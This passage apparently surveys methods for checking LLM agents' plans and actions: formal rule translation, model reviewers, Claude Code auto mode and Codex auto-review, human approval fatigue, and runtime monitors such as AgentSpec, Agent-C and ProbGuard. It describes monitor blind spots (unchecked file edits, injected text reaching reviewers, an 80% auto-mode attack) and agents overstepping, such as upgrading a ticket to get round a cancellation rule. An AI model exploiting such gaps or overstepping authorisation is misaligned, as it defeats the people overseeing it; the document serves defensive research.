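Agentproof checks a graph of 5,000 steps in about a tenth of a second, partly because it ignores a lot of detail. Its rules match the names and labels of steps, so they can't require two calls to concern the same reservation. It treats every branch as possible, so it may report a violation on a path that no real case could take. Its basic test for human approval passes if the graph has a human step anywhere, though a stricter option checks every path to a sensitive tool. In one of the frameworks, it recognises a human step by the word "human" in its name, so a step called "manager_review" would not count.

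### Translating a policy into rules

All these systems prove things about formulas, so someone has to translate an airline's policy from English into formulas first. Dantas and colleagues regard this translation as the bottleneck of the whole field, and cite tests on one benchmark in which language models translated only 24.8% to 34.2% of descriptions correctly.

The *Planetarium* benchmark (2024) tests whether a model can translate a description of a planning problem into PDDL, a standard language in which a file lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. The problems involve stacking blocks, moving balls and painting floor tiles. GPT-4o's output looked valid 94.4% of the time but was correct only 24.8% of the time. Output that looks valid but is wrong is the main danger, because a program can easily reject a formula with a syntax error but has no similarly easy way to detect a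 well-formed formula that means the wrong thing.

Newer models do far better on these problems. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave models about 60 of these problems and let each model repair its output after feedback. GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model, got 27% to 42% right, depending on whether its prompt included an example. GPT-5.5 got 93% to 98% right, and Opus 4.7 got all of them right. The old range therefore doesn't show what current models can do on simple problems.

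Problems with quantities and durations are harder to judge. The outputs of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 passed all the automatic checks in 93% to 100% of cases, but matched the reference answer in only 7% to 25%. The matching test can fail a correct translation that differs in form, so the true accuracy could be anywhere between the two rates. One of the automatic checks was a language model that compared the output with the description. When the researchers audited 24 of its verdicts from the main experiments, which used GPT-4.1-mini, they agreed with 13.

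Models seem to cope fairly well with goals written in people's own words. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected 90 video-game testing goals from colleagues, most of whom had never used PDDL. Six models from 2025 handled 92% to 96% of them correctly. Half the goals could not be expressed with the available vocabulary, and the right response was to say so, but each model wrote a formula for two to four of these. An airline would face the same risk with a rule such as "be considerate to bereaved customers", because a formula would give the false impression that the program was enforcing it.

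Access-control rules, which state who may do what with which data, are closer to an agent's policy than stacking blocks is. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) used models running on a local server to translate 714 sentences from real documents into such rules. The translations were faithful for 95.7% of the sentences and wrong for 31. To find errors, their system translates each rule back into English and has a model check whether it matches the meaning of the original sentence. This check sent 10.5% of the sentences to a person for review and caught 26 of the 31 errors. Tests of form alone are much weaker. In earlier work, the team deliberately made correct rules too broad, for instance by opening a patient's whole record when the sentence allowed access only to the medical identifier. Five structural tests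 caught 9.2% of these errors.

An accuracy of 95.7% per sentence is still low for a whole policy. Soteria's airline test had 24 rules, and if errors were independent, all 24 would be correct about 34% of the time. With the check in place, and if reviewers fixed everything it flagged, that would rise to about 84%.

Results for temporal logic look worse. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), a system built to translate natural language into temporal logic, produced well-formed formulas 93.7% of the time but formulas with the right meaning only 27.8% of the time. It outperformed general models, but those date from 2024, so the test doesn't show how well today's best models would do. In *ActPlane* (2026), a model turned 607 written policies for agents into rules in 34 minutes, and all the rules compiled. This doesn't show that the rules match the policies, because a rule that allows too much can also compile.

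He and colleagues had a model draft the formulas, then went through each policy clause by clause, correcting and adding rules, which took a few hours per benchmark. When they audited their test results, they still found more formulas that misstated the policy and some that were missing. They fixed these, so the published figures come from rules that were partly corrected using the same tasks they were tested on. An airline that wrote its own rules would find its first mistakes while serving real customers.

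### A clean verdict on a bad plan

The published airline rules appear to still contain a mistake of this kind. The policy lets customers cancel if their insurance covers their reason, and the team's fuller version of the cancellation plan accepts only health and weather as reasons. The formula in the paper's appendix omits the reason, so any "yes" in the insurance field is grounds for cancelling.

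Suppose a customer who booked an economy ticket last month, with insurance, simply no longer feels like going. The planner writes the repaired plan from above but skips the calculation of the booking's age and changes one guard:

```
CHECK_RULES:  if resv.insurance = "yes"  → DO_CANCEL
              otherwise                  → NOT_PERMITTED
```

The contract check passes because the cancellation call still has a valid ID. The progress check passes because the two branches cover every case. At DONE, the logs contain a lookup of the right reservation and a No-Flown call that returned "true", and the guard supplies the fact that the customer has insurance. Every condition in the formula holds, so the verifier approves a plan that the airline's policy forbids. The runtime monitor uses the same formula, so it misses the error and allows the cancellation too.

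The rules on compensation have a similar gap. The policy gives $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. One printed formula requires the amount to be either $100 or $50 per passenger, and another requires the flight to be either cancelled or delayed. Neither connects the amount to the event, so a plan that pays a family of three $300 for a delay, instead of the $150 they are due, satisfies both.

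In the benchmark, a separate comparison with the expected final state of the database would probably expose these errors, but a deployed agent has no expected state to compare against. The airline could instead write some plans that its policy forbids, such as the two above, and check that the verifier rejects them. Translating the rules back into English for the user to check helps less if the translation corrects a mistake in the formula. One of the templates in *VeriPlan* turns "There is a dinner party on Wednesday 6:00PM" into a formula with the operator F. A party on Thursday would also satisfy that formula. If the system translated it back as "the party is on Wednesday at 6", the user would approve the faulty formula.

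People sometimes disagree about what the policy means. In one airline task, GPT-5.4-mini without a guardrail upgraded a customer's ticket to business class and then cancelled it, because business tickets qualify for cancellation. The benchmark gave this full marks, but He and colleagues call it a workaround that the policy does not permit. Their printed formula would allow it if the agent looked up the reservation again after the upgrade and found a business ticket. A lawyer or a manager has to decide whether the policy permits this before anyone can write the right formula.

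Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* that their runtime monitor's guarantee assumes the written policy represents what the user intends. The guarantee does not cover unsafe actions that the policy permits.

Other parts of a policy never become formulas. Soteria's 24 formulas describe tool calls, not the conversation, so none of them covers the rule that the customer must explicitly agree to a change. To check that rule, a person or another model has to read what the customer wrote.

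## Review of a plan by another model or by a person

A reviewer, whether a model or a person, judges whether a plan does what the user wants and whether its risk is acceptable, both of which a formal check leaves out. For example, the reviewer may have to judge whether a customer has agreed to a cancellation by writing "I suppose I'll have to cancel, unless you have a later flight." The customer can explain what they want, but the airline has to decide what risk to accept.

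### Review by a second model

A model reviewer usually works in a loop with the planner. It receives the user's goal and the proposed steps, with a prompt to check whether each step serves the goal and whether the plan leaves anything out. It then approves the plan or lists objections. The planner revises the plan to address the objections, and the loop repeats until the reviewer approves or a fixed number of rounds is reached. Nobody has to write a formula first. A reviewer with the airline's policy in its prompt could detect that the faulty cancellation plan never checks for flown flights, but it could also miss this.

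Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025), in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, tested such a loop and reported up to 90% recall (the share of real errors flagged) and 100% precision (the share of flags that were real errors). The team took 100 recordings of people steering a simulated robot through household tasks, with 1,408 actions in total, and marked the mistakes and missing steps by hand. A judge model went through each sequence line by line, tagging actions to remove and steps to add, and a planner model applied the changes. The loop ran for at most five rounds. After the first round, 62% of the sequences needed no further changes, and after the third, 96.5% needed none.

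No single judge achieved both headline figures. The table gives each judge's range across the four planners it worked with.

| Judge | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 85–90% | 80–91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62–68% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 84–89% | 96–99% |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 75–81% | 89–93% |

GPT o4-mini found 90% of the errors in only one pairing, and one in five of its flags there was wrong. DeepSeek-R1's flags were almost always right, but it missed about a third of the errors.

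We can't learn much about dangerous plans from these rates, because most of the errors were clumsy ones, such as picking up a remote control while cooking or switching off a microwave that wasn't on. The judges also did poorly when the reason for a step was far from it in the sequence. In a table-setting task, a judge recommended removing the step that placed a second plate because it looked like a repeat of the first. Airline plans have many such distant links. For example, the result of the first lookup can determine whether the sixth step is allowed.

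Dantas and colleagues rate the study at high risk of bias and classify it as an after-the-fact check. The study used recordings of finished tasks, and its aim was to clean up training data. It therefore doesn't show how often a judge would stop a harmful plan before it ran.

### Shared mistakes and shared text

A reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the planner. Suppose a planner gets 10 of 100 plans wrong and a reviewer misses 10% of errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, about one bad plan gets through. But if both take "insurance that covers the reason" to mean any insurance, the reviewer will pass every plan with this mistake. Del Rosario and colleagues therefore advise giving an automated reviewer a different prompt, persona or model from the planner's. A different model is probably the safest choice, because a new persona leaves the model's training unchanged. The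 household study can't show whether this is true, because people produced the sequences that the judges checked.

Prompt injection can mislead the reviewer as well as the agent if the reviewer reads the same injected text while checking the agent's work.

Claude Code's reviewer avoids this by receiving only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It doesn't receive tool results, which is where injected instructions usually arrive, or the agent's own prose, which might persuade it to approve a bad call. When Anthropic added the prose and the tool results, the reviewer got worse at catching cases where the agent had overstepped. When Anthropic provided only the tool calls, the reviewer missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

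If the results are hidden and the agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job number or invented it. An airline that used this design would still need its formal rule on where refund amounts come from. The design also treats whatever the user types as trusted input, so a customer's false claim about a supervisor's approval would reach the airline's reviewer.

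Delegation creates a similar problem, because an agent that receives a job from another agent treats that job as authorised, as CaMeL's messaging agent did. Claude Code's reviewer therefore checks the job when the first agent hands it over, while it can still compare the job with the person's original request. It also checks the second agent's actions before the results go back.

### Auto-review in Codex and auto mode in Claude Code

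Both OpenAI and Anthropic now use model reviewers in their coding agents, though on single tool calls rather than whole plans.

In Codex, the sandbox determines which calls need review. The agent can read files, edit those in its permitted folders and run local commands without asking. If a call needs to go outside those limits, such as to reach the network, a separate agent decides whether to allow it, a feature called auto-review. The reviewing agent receives the planned action and recent context, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. It weighs the user's intent, the security policy and the likely harm. If it refuses, it gives a reason so that Codex can look for a safer way.

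*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

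Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read and search files without review. The agent can also edit project files without review, because programmers can inspect those edits through version control. Most other calls, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block each one. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it flags a call, it then reasons about the call more carefully. A blocked agent can try another approach, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it has to ask the user. Anthropic first made auto mode the default on only some plans, which it announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) now lists it as the starting mode on every plan.

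Both companies have published miss rates, some for what they call overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

| Reviewer | Test | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% |
| Auto-review | Harmful runs in MonitoringBench, where one refusal counts as a catch | 3.9% |
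| Auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Auto mode | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after fixes | 7% |

The false-alarm rate was 0.9% for auto-review, measured on real requests that users had approved, and 0.4% for auto mode, measured on 10,000 real tool calls. Auto-review's true rate may be lower, because users approve nearly everything, so some of the refusals may have been right.

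The tests differ too much to show which product is safer. The 17% miss rate is probably the best guide to everyday risk, because it comes from actions Claude actually tried to take. But with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%. The second pass accounts for much of the 17%. The first pass alone missed 6.6% of these actions, but it also blocked 8.5% of harmless calls.

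In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent might force-push, overwriting the shared history. The classifier would take the request as permission and let the call through. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. This is discouraging because judging intent is the main thing a model reviewer is supposed to add to a formal check.

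Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, most blocks will be mistakes if dangerous calls are rare. Suppose 10 calls in 10,000 are dangerous. At Anthropic's rates, the classifier would block about 8 of them along with about 40 harmless calls, so five blocks in six would be wrong. These mistakes are tolerable when the agent can try another way, but they would be a nuisance if every block ended the task or called in a person.

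Outside tests have given mixed results. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 prompt-injection attempts against Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. The success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review was 5.83%. However, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models even without a reviewer, so the models themselves account for most of the resistance. Weeks later, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported that the researcher Johann Rehberger had an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time.

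Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much higher miss rate in a test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions, partly because the agent made many risky changes by editing project files, which the classifier never checks. Auto-review has a similar gap. OpenAI warns in its documentation that Auto-review evaluates an action only when the agent asks to cross a boundary. If the airline used a reviewer like this, it would have to make sure that every cancellation and refund counted as crossing the boundary.

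### People reviewing whole plans

Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the agent analyses the task and proposes a plan before it changes anything. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of permission prompts. The difference suggests that people read the plans, though a rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, since the user may prefer another approach.

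People who review a plan don't necessarily find its flaws. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people used an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than today's. Each person did six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking flights. The assistant's initial plan was sound for three tasks and flawed for the other three. One group could edit the plans, another could approve or correct each action during the run, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome, and later whether they trusted the execution.

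The researchers counted trust in a plan as well placed if the person trusted a plan that had full marks for quality or distrusted one that didn't. Between 75% and 97% of each group got this right on the tasks with sound initial plans, but only 3% to 27% did on the tasks with flawed plans. Most people trusted whatever plan they saw. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement." Being able to edit the plan didn't improve people's judgement.

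The scoring is a little harsh. The plan for the credit card task didn't get full marks, but the assistant got the right result in 78% of the fully automatic runs, so people had some reason to trust it. The currency task is a clearer failure. The user wanted two exchanges, and the plan put both in one step. The assistant could carry out only one action per step, as the tutorial had explained, so it missed one. Every fully automatic run failed, yet 89% of the people in that group had trusted the plan.

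Letting people edit the plans had mixed effects. On the currency task, it raised the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. On an alarm-setting task, where the initial plan was already correct, the success rate was 95% when people could not intervene and 75% when they could edit only the plan.

Involvement during the run helped more consistently, though the benefit was clear on only one task, planning a trip to Japan. The assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. It succeeded 6% of the time when nobody could intervene and 23% when people could correct its actions. Across all six tasks, the group that could intervene in both the planning and the run succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 54% for the group that could intervene in neither. The extra control also took more mental effort.

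Today's models write better plans, so a reviewer will see fewer flaws, but the remaining ones may be harder to find. He, Demartini and Gadiraju think people trusted the flawed plans mainly because the plans looked plausible.

### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

With permission prompts, the user approves one call at a time, often in the middle of other work. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts, up from an earlier 93%. Since most calls are harmless, the approval rate alone doesn't show that people are careless.

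Anthropic had a research company plant a clearly dangerous command in one prompt during coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of the commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no code of their own at stake, so people protecting their own systems might do better. Low stakes don't explain the decline over a session, though, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

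Data from real use is consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users may choose different modes for different kinds of work.

The decline in attention is known as approval fatigue, and it isn't surprising given how long careful review takes:

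time per day = prompts per day × seconds per prompt

Anthropic puts the number of approval prompts at dozens or hundreds a day. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how long people took to approve or refuse an agent's requests. The median was 16 seconds with a short description of the action and 39 seconds with a full log of what the agent had done so far. At 200 prompts a day, reviewing takes about 54 minutes with the short description and more than two hours with the log. Someone who clicks "approve" after two seconds gets through all 200 in less than seven minutes. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a person who sees 200 a day will see a dangerous one about every five working days.

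*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that a tool shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a sign of what the user will want, because people approve out of habit or just to keep work moving.

Many prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, and in 31, the prompt hadn't made clear what the command would do. For instance, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file.

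### Reducing the number of prompts

Users can most easily get fewer prompts by telling the agent to always allow a certain kind of command, but such rules are often far too broad. A rule that allows every command beginning with `python` lets the agent run any Python program, which can do almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had this rule. Auto mode ignores such broad rules because they would let the riskiest commands bypass the classifier. Some users turn the prompts off altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with prompts off.

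A sandbox also reduces prompts, since the agent can act freely inside it. But *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that this works only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly. A sandbox would also do little for the airline, whose agent has to change real bookings and send real money.

Approving the plan once instead of each step saves many prompts, and people seem to give plans more attention. But the plan gives only the source of a refund amount, so the airline's reviewer could approve a refund without knowing whether it was $80 or $8,000.

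The remaining option is to have a model answer the approval prompts. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found that commercial agents often offer no other alternative to manual approval, and that users may have little or no control over how the model decides.

### Approval by risk

Another option is to involve a person only when the risk is high. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend that the agent pause for human approval before a payment, a change to a live database or an important email. The airline could let lookups run freely, approve small refunds that pass the formal checks, and send a person only the large refunds and any cases the model reviewer was unsure about. If this reduced 200 prompts a day to 10, the person could spend 33 seconds on each and finish in under six minutes.

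A call whose risk is rated too low may get no human review. A limit on the size of each refund also doesn't stop an agent from paying hundreds of small ones.

In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found no product that adjusted its approvals to the risk in this way. Auto-review and auto mode come close, because a model decides which calls are too risky. But they normally block those calls and let the agent try something else. They ask the user only when the agent can't make progress.

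Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its testers caught few dangerous commands, so this advice probably works only if people see review prompts rarely enough to read them.

### Showing the exact effects

The remaining option is to make each prompt easier to judge. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, then asks for permission to send it. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks normal, so a prompt that describes only the sending of the file gives the user no reason to refuse.

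The team tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, each of whom judged 12 requests. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
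| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen showed that the attachment contained material from the full invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The user had to decide whether that was acceptable. The screen's details came from a record of the agent's calls, not from the agent's own summary.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the combined effect is uncertain. After adjustment, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the screen stating the combined effect reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with either screen.

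The volunteers also saw far more unsafe requests than a real user would. With the short description, they refused 45% of them. Anthropic's testers each saw one dangerous command among ordinary prompts, and 13.6% of them refused it. The two studies used different people and tasks, but the gap suggests that even a good screen will do worse when unsafe requests are rare.

A screen like this depends on a program that traces where the contents of each file came from. In a separate test, the team's program detected 107 of 120 violations, reported missing evidence for six, and did not flag the other seven.

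*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether the user can recover from an action. For the airline, such a prompt would name the passenger and the flight, give the refund amount from the booking record, and warn that the agent cannot reinstate a cancelled booking.

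## Keeping execution within the approved plan

Whoever approves a plan relies on the facts at the time and on how the tools are supposed to behave. The run can still end in a forbidden action if the facts change before the agent acts, the executor departs from the plan, or a tool doesn't behave as specified. A runtime monitor can catch some of these actions just before they take effect, depending on what information it uses. Whether the customer still gets any help depends largely on what happens after the monitor blocks a call.

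### A reservation that changes after approval

Suppose a customer books a two-flight trip one evening and asks the airline's agent at 8:00 the next morning to cancel it. The agent looks up the reservation, gets "true" from No-Flown and calculates that the booking is 12 hours old, so the plan passes every check. The agent then lists the details and waits for the customer to agree, as the policy requires. The customer boards the first flight at 8:30, lands at 10:00 and only then answers "yes". The agent cancels the partly used ticket.

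The monitor that He and colleagues built would allow this because it checks the agent's trace, not the airline's database. The order rule requires an earlier No-Flown call on the same reservation that returned "true". The trace contains one, and the rule doesn't limit how old it may be. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use error. Asking the customer to confirm is a sensible precaution, but the facts could change during the two-hour wait.

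The airline could write a stricter rule. If a tool recorded each confirmation in the trace, the rule could require the flown-flight check to come after it:

∀ c : Cancel-Resv. ∃ k : Confirmed. ∃ c′ : No-Flown. k ≺ c′ ≺ c ∧ k.rid = c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c′.result = true

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a tool that only records the customer's approval. The paper's monitor, Agent-C, can also query live data just before a tool call, so a rule doesn't have to rely on an older result in the trace.

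Both methods shorten the gap without closing it, because another program could still change the reservation between the fresh check and the cancellation. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the data, which isn't true of an airline whose gate staff update the same records. To close the gap, the airline has to build the check into the cancellation tool, so that the database checks the flown status and cancels the ticket in one indivisible step.

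### Departures from the plan and broken contracts

A monitor that checks only the rules misses an executor's departure from its plan unless the departure breaks a rule. Suppose the customer has two reservations that qualify for cancellation, and the agent looks up, checks and cancels the wrong one. The agent has followed every rule about order and data, but nobody approved that cancellation. To stop it, the monitor would also have to compare the call with the approved plan, as Soteria's strict mode does.

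Broken contracts are harder to catch in time. The monitor in He et al. can compare a result with the contract only after the tool has run, and it relies on what the tool reports. If a refund tool sends the money to the wrong card but returns an ordinary success message, the result matches the contract and the run continues.

### AgentSpec: rules attached to calls

The simplest kind of monitor attaches a fixed rule to a type of call. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) give each rule a trigger, a check and a response. A rule for the airline might look like this:

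```
rule @flown_ticket
trigger  cancel_reservation
check    some_flight_flown
enforce  stop
end
```

When the agent proposes a cancellation, AgentSpec runs `some_flight_flown`, a function written by a developer in ordinary code. The function receives the user's instruction and the run so far, including the proposed action. If it returns "true", AgentSpec can end the run, ask the user, carry out an action chosen in advance, or have the model re-examine its decision. Events can also trigger a check, such as the start of rain for a self-driving car.

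Wang and colleagues gave a code-writing agent 750 risky instructions, such as to copy sensitive files. The agent planned to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The paper's headline figure of over 90% seems to exclude two categories in which the agent ran code but didn't do the risky thing. Acting as the user, the team then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm.

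In a simulated household, an agent without AgentSpec completed up to 79% of hazardous instructions, depending on the category. With AgentSpec, it completed none in any of the ten categories, and its completion rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule lets the agent pour liquid only onto listed objects that may get wet, such as houseplants. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the results show how well such rules work against foreseen hazards. OpenAI's o1 model also generated a set of rules, one of which banned all pouring.

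The checks took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while a run of the code agent took about 25 seconds. AgentSpec therefore adds little delay, and it suits actions that are dangerous in themselves. However, its rule language has no terms for "before" and "after", so a developer has to program any rule about the order of actions into a check function.

### Agent-C: rules about sequences

Agent-C's language has operators for specifying the sequence of actions. For example, one of its rules for an online shop lets the agent look up an order only if it has already found the customer's ID from an e-mail address and the shop's database shows that the order belongs to that customer.

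Agent-C checks the type of each argument in a tool call as the model writes it. When the call is complete, but before it runs, Agent-C adds it to the trace and passes the trace and the rules to a solver, which determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. The call goes ahead if some continuation of the run could still satisfy the rules. For example, if a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, the agent may open a file because it can still close it later. If the agent tries to finish with the file open, Agent-C ends the run with an error.

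When a call fails, Agent-C has the model write another. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the operator can read these probabilities, Agent-C deletes the failed call and resumes from just before it, with a penalty against repeating the violation. Commercial providers don't reveal all the probabilities, so with their models Agent-C requests a whole new response. If the attempts run out, Agent-C adds an error message to the prompt for the next step.

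The table gives results for 50 simulated airline tasks. DynaGuard is a model that judges each call against the written policy.

| Model | Monitor | Followed the rules | Completed the task and followed the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 70.0% | 42.0% |
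| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | None | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 42.8% |

As with Soteria, the 100% follows from the design, because Agent-C blocks whatever breaks the rules. The last column is more informative. Agent-C more than doubled Qwen's rate but raised the rates of the two stronger models by less than 5 points. AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C with Qwen3-32B on these tasks, but Agent-C was ahead with two smaller Qwen models and on all the shop tasks.

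The benefit for strong models was clearer when the customer was dishonest. In 17 shop tasks, a simulated customer pressed for something the policy forbids, such as a refund to a PayPal account for an order paid by credit card. Sonnet 4.5 had the policy in its prompt but still completed the harmful action in 29% of these tasks without a monitor, compared with none with Agent-C. Agent-C was also slower, averaging 480 seconds per task with Qwen3-32B, compared with 409 with AgentSpec and 333 with no monitor.

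### ProbGuard: predicting a violation

AgentSpec and Agent-C normally intervene when the agent proposes a call that breaks a rule. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that intervenes earlier, when past runs suggest that the current one is likely to end badly.

A developer first chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. For a household robot these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for ten minutes. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard goes through recorded runs and counts how often each state follows another. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. The estimated chance of moving from state i to state j is

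P(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

where nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from i to j, nᵢ is the number of all moves out of i, and kᵢ is the number of states that can follow i. Adding 1 keeps a possible move from getting a probability of zero just because it never occurred in the recordings.

During a run, ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold θ. In one example with θ set to 0.9, the probability is 0.86 because a robot plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on. ProbGuard can halt the run, or it can add a warning to the prompt that names the rule and the predicted risk, though the agent can ignore the warning.

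The ProbGuard team tested both responses on household tasks with an agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model.

| Response | θ | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Without monitoring, the unsafe and completed rates add up to 100%, which suggests that no run counted as both. If so, halting at the strictest threshold left 87% of tasks neither unsafe nor completed. Warning instead of halting at that threshold preserved most of the completed work but allowed over five times as many unsafe runs.

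ProbGuard also monitored self-driving software that doesn't use a language model. With θ at 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives and gave warnings between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before a violation, though the shortest would leave a driver no time to react. With θ at 0.7, the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds before a violation, but ProbGuard also raised a false alarm on every safe drive.

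The predictions depend on the recordings and on the chosen facts. The team used 30 runs per task, but calculated that formally guaranteeing an estimate accurate to within 10 percentage points would take at least 185 runs, and sometimes far more. Facts that the developer leaves out also can't affect the prediction. If the airline's chain didn't include whether the customer had flown since the last check, it would give the same probability of a wrongful cancellation at 8:00 and at 10:00.

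### The safe success rate

A monitor can reduce violations by preventing the agent from doing its job, and an agent can complete more tasks by ignoring the rules. The safe success rate (SSR) counts only tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking a rule. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, define it as

SSR = (1/n) Σᵢ Rᵢ(1 − Vᵢ)

Here n is the number of tasks. Rᵢ is 1 if task i ends with the correct result and 0 otherwise, and Vᵢ is 1 if the agent broke at least one rule during the task and 0 otherwise.

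Suppose the airline's agent handles ten requests and leaves the database in the correct state in seven. In two of these seven, it cancels without checking for flown flights, and the result is correct only because the customers hadn't flown. It also breaks a rule in one of the three failures. The agent succeeds in 70% of the tasks and follows the rules in 70%, but its safe success rate is (7 − 2)/10, or 50%.

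The safe success rate is the best single measure for deciding whether to install a monitor, though it does not distinguish small lapses from disastrous ones.

### The verifier tax

Sah and colleagues measured this rate on τ-Bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, with 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks. They tested two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three designs. In the simplest, the model called tools directly. In the second, the same model also acted as a planner and as a verifier that checked each proposed action in general terms. The third added the policy's rules to the verifier's prompt. They ran each task three times per model and design, for a total of 2,970 runs.

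In the shop, the verifier running on GPT-OSS-20B blocked 94.1% of the rule-breaking calls the agent proposed. Yet the safe success rate was below 5% in every combination of model, design and task type except one, which reached 5.3%. Checking also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as calling tools directly. Sah and colleagues call this overhead the verifier tax.

The unguarded agents had a safe success rate of just 0% to 2.6%, so blocking didn't cause the low rate, though it did little to raise it.

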